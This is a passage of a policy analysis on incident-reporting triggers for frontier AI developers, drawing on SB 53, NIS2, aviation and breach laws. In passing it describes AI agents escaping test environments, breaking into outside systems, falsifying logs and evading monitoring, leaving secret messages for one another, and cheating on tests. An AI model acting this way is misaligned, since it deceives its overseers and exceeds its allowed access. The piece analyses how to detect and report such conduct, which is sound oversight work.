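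The order worked only partly in its best-known case. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The order clearly required Cruise to report the crash, and Cruise sent NHTSA a report the next day. But Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of a follow-up ten days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

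The trigger had moved the dispute from whether Cruise should report to whether its report was true, which is much easier for an investigator to settle. The case also shows that a "short and plain statement", which is all SB 53 requires, lets a company omit a lot. Companies reporting an AI incident should at least have to answer specific questions, such as which outside systems the model reached and whether it did anything after staff first tried to stop it.

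NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they could leave out automated-vehicle crashes that caused only minor property damage. NHTSA could make these changes without a new statute. A regulator with that flexibility can drop reports that are no longer useful, but a less demanding administration can also use it to collect less.

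### "Capable of causing" disruption

The European Union's first directive on the security of important networks, from 2016, required operators of essential services to report incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of those services. An intruder could spend months inside a power company's systems without the company having to report it, as long as the electricity supply continued. The directive's replacement, NIS2, also covers an incident that "is capable of causing severe operational disruption" or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

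"Capable of" is a lower bar than "likely to". An operator that finds an intruder with full control of its network can't avoid reporting by saying that the intruder would probably have done nothing. The wording doesn't remove self-assessment, though, because the operator still has to judge what the intruder could have done. It might persuade itself that an intruder who could read files but not change them wasn't capable of disrupting anything.

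The Commission has since replaced part of that judgment with measurable tests. A 2024 regulation for cloud services, data centres and some other digital companies treats an incident as significant if, for instance, it can cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The theft of trade secrets also counts. AI laws could likewise set a general standard in the statute and list concrete events in rules that officials can update.

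NIS2 also splits the report into stages. The affected organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, mainly to indicate whether the cause seems malicious and whether other countries could be affected. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report, normally within a month after that. Reporting near misses is voluntary. Like breach notification laws, NIS2 places these duties on the organisation that suffers the incident, so an AI law would have to extend them to the developer.

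### A draft trigger with two levels

A trigger for AI incidents could borrow the visible facts from the crash order and the stages from NIS2. At the first level, a developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one of these events had happened, whether in training, testing, internal use or public use:

- One of its models entered someone else's computer system without permission, and no user had named that system as a target.
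- Someone copied or gained access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation.
- A model switched off, evaded or falsified the developer's monitoring.
- A model got past at least one of the barriers meant to confine it.
- The developer halted a test, training run or release because a model had done something its staff did not expect.

The fifth event is a substitute for surprise that depends on what the company did, which leaves a record, rather than on what its staff say they expected. But a developer might keep a test running to avoid having to report a halt, so this event should only supplement the other four.

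Tests need an exception, because developers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The exception could cover anything they had told the model to attempt in a written test plan, provided that the effects stayed inside the test environment. Under SB 53, the question is whether an evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", which is easier to dispute afterwards than a plan written beforehand and a record of network traffic.

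At the second level, the developer would have to file a full report within 30 days if the event affected anyone outside the company, if weights left its control, or if a similar event had happened before. Officials could also ask for a full report after reading a notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence, with a simple notice first and the details after the developer has dealt with the incident, so that reporting doesn't distract staff from stopping it. They list questions the developer could answer in a full report, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

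The table applies SB 53 and this draft to two real incidents and three invented ones.

| Event | SB 53 | Early notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable; Cal OES said no | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare break-in | No, on the public facts | Yes | Yes |
| Weights stolen, nobody injured | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked escape attempt | Probably not | Only if the model got past a barrier | Only if it had happened before, or officials ask |
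| Ordinary jailbreak | No | No | No |

The Hugging Face attack meets the draft's first, third and fourth conditions, any one of which would require a notice. Nobody would have to decide whether the faked logs demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. The first notice might also have come before July, because it would have been due once staff had reason to believe that a model had got past a barrier, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack.

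In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to send a notice by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed the Australian agency. The agency would have benefited only if the office that received the notice had passed it on.

The two laws differ most on the stolen weights, because a notice sent before anyone is hurt gives officials a chance to warn likely targets or help trace the thieves.

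Blocked escape attempts are the hardest case. If an agent tries to reach the internet and the first barrier stops it, a regulator could learn from the attempt, but models may make thousands of such attempts during tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The draft requires a notice only if the agent passed one barrier and a second one stopped it. Developers could report the other attempts as totals in the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 already requires. GovAI's recommendation on near misses might go further, depending on how a law defined a near miss.

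The draft leaves out jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, for example to write an insulting poem or explain how to pick a lock. Users do this constantly, and officials would learn almost nothing from a separate notice for each one. The draft also leaves out attacks in which criminals direct a model at a named victim. These may do more damage than runaway agents, but they are a different problem, and lawmakers who want them reported should write a separate trigger.

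### Would officials receive too many reports?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that a trigger based on break-ins would not produce too many reports to read, at least at first. It would have produced only three notices from Anthropic's search of its test logs. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A small office can read dozens of short notices, and HHS accepts tens of thousands of small breach reports a year.

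Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports. But CISA's system covers critical infrastructure across the whole economy, while SB 53 covers only frontier model developers.

The number of reports could grow quickly as people use more agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. If many agents make the same mistake, the law could allow one notice to cover all the incidents.

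Matias and Zhang's larger concern is that incidents also happen outside frontier companies. In an experiment they describe, University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Frontier developers might never see such an attack. Rewording the trigger can't fix that, because the problem is who has to report.

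### Who keeps the list current?

Any list of reportable events will miss some. Few people drafting a law in 2024 would have thought to include agents that leave secret messages for one another. Legislators can add to a list later. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has done this several times, adding data types to its breach notification law as new threats emerged. This process is probably too slow for AI, where a year can bring several new kinds of incident.

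An agency with rulemaking power could add events faster and remove those that people no longer learn much from. New York's new office may have enough power to do this. Cal OES can't change California's own trigger, though it can adopt regulations that recognise equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules.

Leaving the whole definition to an agency would be a mistake. In 2022, Congress passed a law on cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure and left CISA to define which incidents count. In a warning about the phrase "critical safety incident", *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the definition was still unsettled four years later. A statute can avoid that delay by including an initial list of reportable incidents that applies immediately and letting the agency change it after public consultation.

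California may soon have a chance to define which events trigger a report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Any bill will need to name the events it covers, because "expanded reporting" could mean longer reports about the same few catastrophes rather than reports about more kinds of events.

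## What would make a self-assessing AI developer report?

Even when a law defines its trigger clearly, the developer will usually be the first to decide whether an incident counts. Lawmakers can make not reporting worse for the developer than reporting by raising the penalty, the chance of discovery or the chance that a court finds a duty to report, or by making reporting less burdensome.

The model that falsified a log to hide a skipped check is a useful test case because its developer's engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the incident shows the increased risk of catastrophe that California's SB 53 requires for reporting.

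### Presume that the incident is reportable

If incidents were presumed reportable, the developer would have to report the falsified log unless it could show that the risk had not materially increased. HIPAA's presumption made it easier for HHS to act against Sentara, though nobody has shown that it made hospitals report more.

A presumption in favor of reporting would turn disagreement among an AI developer's engineers, which is now an excuse not to report, into a reason to do so. It would make a court more likely to find a duty to report when the facts are unclear. The presumption would need to be triggered by a specific fact, such as any deception of the developer's monitoring. Otherwise it would cover every strange thing a model does.

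The main weakness is that an honest developer might rarely be able to rebut it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Almost every falsified log would then be reportable, much as almost every misdirected letter is in Poland. Reporting that often is acceptable when it means sending a short notice to a state office, but would be excessive if each report were a public announcement.

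### Set a deadline for the assessment

A deadline stops a developer from deliberating indefinitely. In the Clinical Labs case, the court could measure the company against Australia's 30-day target. The SEC's rule on materiality decisions sets no such target.

OpenAI still had not classified the Hugging Face attack when California legislators questioned the company in August. A law could give developers ten days from the first reasonable suspicion to assess an incident, and treat an unfinished assessment as a failure to rebut the presumption. A developer that missed the deadline would then have to report the incident.

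Ten days is short for an incident involving many agents and a huge number of log entries, so some developers would rush. Letting them file a provisional report would help. A deadline also wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't suspect an incident because it never looks for one.

### Keep a register that officials can inspect

Developers could keep a register of the incidents they decided not to report. When Canada inspected similar records at telecommunications companies, it found doubtful decisions that regulators normally don't see.

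The entry for the falsified log would record what the model did, who reviewed it, what evidence they looked at and why they decided against reporting. Large developers could attach a list of register entries to the risk summaries they already send Cal OES, and officials could ask to see a sample of the full entries. This makes unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, and makes it hard for a developer to replace its written reason with a better one later.

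The developer still controls what goes into the register. Inspectors could partly correct for this by comparing the register with alerts from the developer's own monitoring software and asking the developer to explain any alert with no matching entry. Some Canadian companies withheld records as confidential legal advice, so an AI law should require developers to record the facts separately from their lawyers' opinions.

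### Penalise a failure to assess

The Clinical Labs case shows that a court can penalise a poor assessment separately from a late report. An AI law could list the minimum steps in an assessment:

- preserve the logs;
- establish which outside systems the model reached;
- search for similar events in the past;
- have someone outside the team that ran the model review the findings.

If nobody at the developer had taken these steps after finding the falsified log, the Attorney General could seek a penalty without proving anything about catastrophic risk, so a vague threshold wouldn't reduce this penalty.

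A developer could take all four steps and still reach the conclusion that suits it. The law should also state that the duty applies even if the incident turns out not to be reportable, because the Clinical Labs judgment suggests that the Australian duty may not apply in that case.

### Make a named officer sign

Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US listed companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, also requires senior executives of banks and insurers to sign an annual statement about compliance with its cybersecurity rules.

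The evidence from cyber incidents is mixed. Joseph Sullivan of Uber was convicted for concealing a breach, not for misjudging a threshold. The SEC's case against SolarWinds' head of information security, which it later dropped, raised fears that others would put less in writing.

An AI developer's signing officer should be outside the team that built or tested the model and able to go directly to the board. The signature matters because it makes the person who decides whether to report personally liable for a false statement. Anyone would take that liability seriously, while a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

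The officer could be unfairly blamed for facts that subordinates never passed on, or could report everything out of fear. Limiting liability to false or reckless statements would reduce both risks.

### Victims, whistleblowers and auditors

The other way to raise the chance of discovery is to rely less on the firm. Complaints exposed Sentara and most of the unreported breaches in the Polish cases. Members of the public can report AI incidents to Cal OES, but victims may not know whose agent broke in or, like Services Australia, may not know that anything happened. Developers could make their agents' network traffic traceable and staff a contact address for victims. But an agent that evades monitoring might also hide where it came from.

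Employees know far more than victims. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that developers may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or violate SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds the falsified log may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government. But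 most of the 2026 incidents probably broke no reporting duty. The narrow trigger therefore weakens whistleblower protection too, because an employee would often have no violation of that duty to report.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and a share of a $1 million penalty would be poor compensation for risking a career.

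An independent auditor of the kind Illinois will require doesn't need to take that risk, and could compare the register with the logs and check whether staff followed the reporting procedure. Auditors are better suited to this than to judging whether a model is safe because, as Cotra puts it, developers don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The familiar weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

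### Evaluators with inside access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and said their role would include reporting incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it.

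Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, says that the six METR staff have company laptops and internal tools, and that METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

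OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo or METR could find an unreported incident.

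| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out | Information in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any results about models used only internally |
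| What the evaluator can say about it | What kind of redactions Anthropic made and whether they were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR used such access in one of its first reports, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a rare case of an outsider checking a developer's self-assessment against internal evidence and publicly disagreeing with it.

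METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning. This is not inevitable, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four companies, had no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

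OpenAI's terms are tighter. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

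Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, which matters for incidents because victims may need a warning within days.

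The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for incident reporting, because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require that the state receive the same unredacted findings. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, so fear of helping competitors would be a weak reason to refuse to share them with the state.

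*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. The November review suggests that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic anyway. But a company that can revoke access is most likely to do so when relations are worst, and a statutory right of access would solve that problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

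### The developer that looks hardest

All these mechanisms could penalize developers for looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching its own records, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident the same way. A developer that deleted its logs after an hour, as Medlab's firewalls did, would have had nothing to report. If each discovery costs $5 million, a search that finds three incidents costs $15 million. A developer that didn't search would also look safer.

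A minimum monitoring duty removes some of that advantage. The law could require developers to record what their agents do on outside networks, keep the records for a year and search them after any serious incident at another company. A developer without logs would then be breaking the law. However, the duty would be expensive to meet, and detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

Confidentiality makes reporting less embarrassing. SB 53 already provides it, but other developers can't learn from a confidential report unless the agency publishes a version without names. Even then, anonymity is hard to preserve because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

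### What American aviation forgives

The best-known example of limited protection from penalties is in aviation. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year, and in 1976 handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

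Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or a lack of competence or qualification, and a pilot found to have broken a rule in the previous five years doesn't qualify. Reports about crimes and accidents also lose their confidentiality.

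California could waive the penalty when an AI developer promptly reports an incident that reveals an inadvertent breach of its own safety framework. The waiver would not cover a false report, a decision to switch off monitoring, or a repeat of the same failure. It would also not cover an incident that had already caused serious harm, following aviation's exclusion of accidents.

The comparison is limited because the aviation system relies on voluntary reports from individuals who fear for their licences. A company has more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, and a waiver of state penalties affects neither. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is. The waiver should therefore supplement a reporting duty.

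### Can the agency use what it receives?

Incident reports are of little use unless the people reading them understand both the statute and how AI agents behave. Cal OES, for example, may have overlooked deception, the one category that arguably covered the Hugging Face attack.

Checking a report takes technical expertise and access to evidence. Technical staff for Canada's commissioner tried using MGM's stolen data, so the commissioner could reject MGM's claim that it was hard to use. Cal OES would need staff who can read agents' logs and a right to demand those logs, but SB 53 makes it optional for developers to send more information after the first short report.

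New York may be better placed to catch unreported incidents. In 2021 its Department of Financial Services fined a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, $1.5 million after its examiners came across an email breach that the lender had neither properly investigated nor reported. If the department's AI office gets similar access to developers' records, it won't have to wait for developers to report incidents themselves.

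Acting on a report can mean warning a victim or seeking a penalty. An emergency agency may be well suited to giving warnings, but only California's Attorney General can seek penalties. A small office could start by reading every notice, checking a sample of register entries and passing on urgent warnings the same day. It could also use outside experts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

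### What could a regulator verify about OpenAI?

Two disputes over SB 53 show which promises a regulator can check. In both, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused a developer of breaching its duty to follow its published safety framework, not its duty to report incidents.

The first began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It admitted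 that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect measures and expert judgment.

A regulator would struggle to prove OpenAI wrong, because it would have to settle what the framework meant and then measure something OpenAI itself can't measure reliably.

The second dispute is easier to settle. In May, OpenAI published a new framework that said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It did publish evaluations under an older framework, but the Midas Project says those evaluations don't assess loss of control.

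OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally, so their absence doesn't prove a violation. The Attorney General could ask for the documents and check whether they existed before each release. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has asked for them. Incident assessments could be checked the same way if the law required developers to produce a dated, signed record for each one.

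### Which term does each mechanism change?

The table uses invented numbers. In the first row, reporting costs $5 million, the penalty is $20 million, the chance of discovery is 30%, and the chance that a court finds a duty to report is 40%. Each later row changes one thing.

| Mechanism | What changes | Expected penalty for silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $2.4 million | $5 million |
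| Presumption with a deadline | Chance of a duty rises to 80% | $4.8 million | $5 million |
| Register, victims, whistleblowers, auditors or evaluators | Chance of discovery rises to 60% | $4.8 million | $5 million |
| $10 million penalty for failing to assess | Adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the threshold | $5.4 million | $5 million |
| Confidentiality and limited protection | Reporting becomes cheaper | $2.4 million | $2 million |

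Neither the presumption nor the register is quite enough by itself to make the developer report. Together they raise the expected penalty to $9.6 million, which is enough. The other two mechanisms are outside this calculation. A signature changes the consequences of the decision for the officer, and a monitoring duty determines whether the developer knows about the incident.

With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the same combination produces an expected penalty of only $480,000. Until California raises the maximum, developers have more reason to worry about their reputation than about the fine. Reputational damage depends far more on whether an incident is discovered than on whether a court would find a duty to report it, so registers, whistleblowers and inside evaluators would probably do more to encourage reporting in California today than a presumption would.
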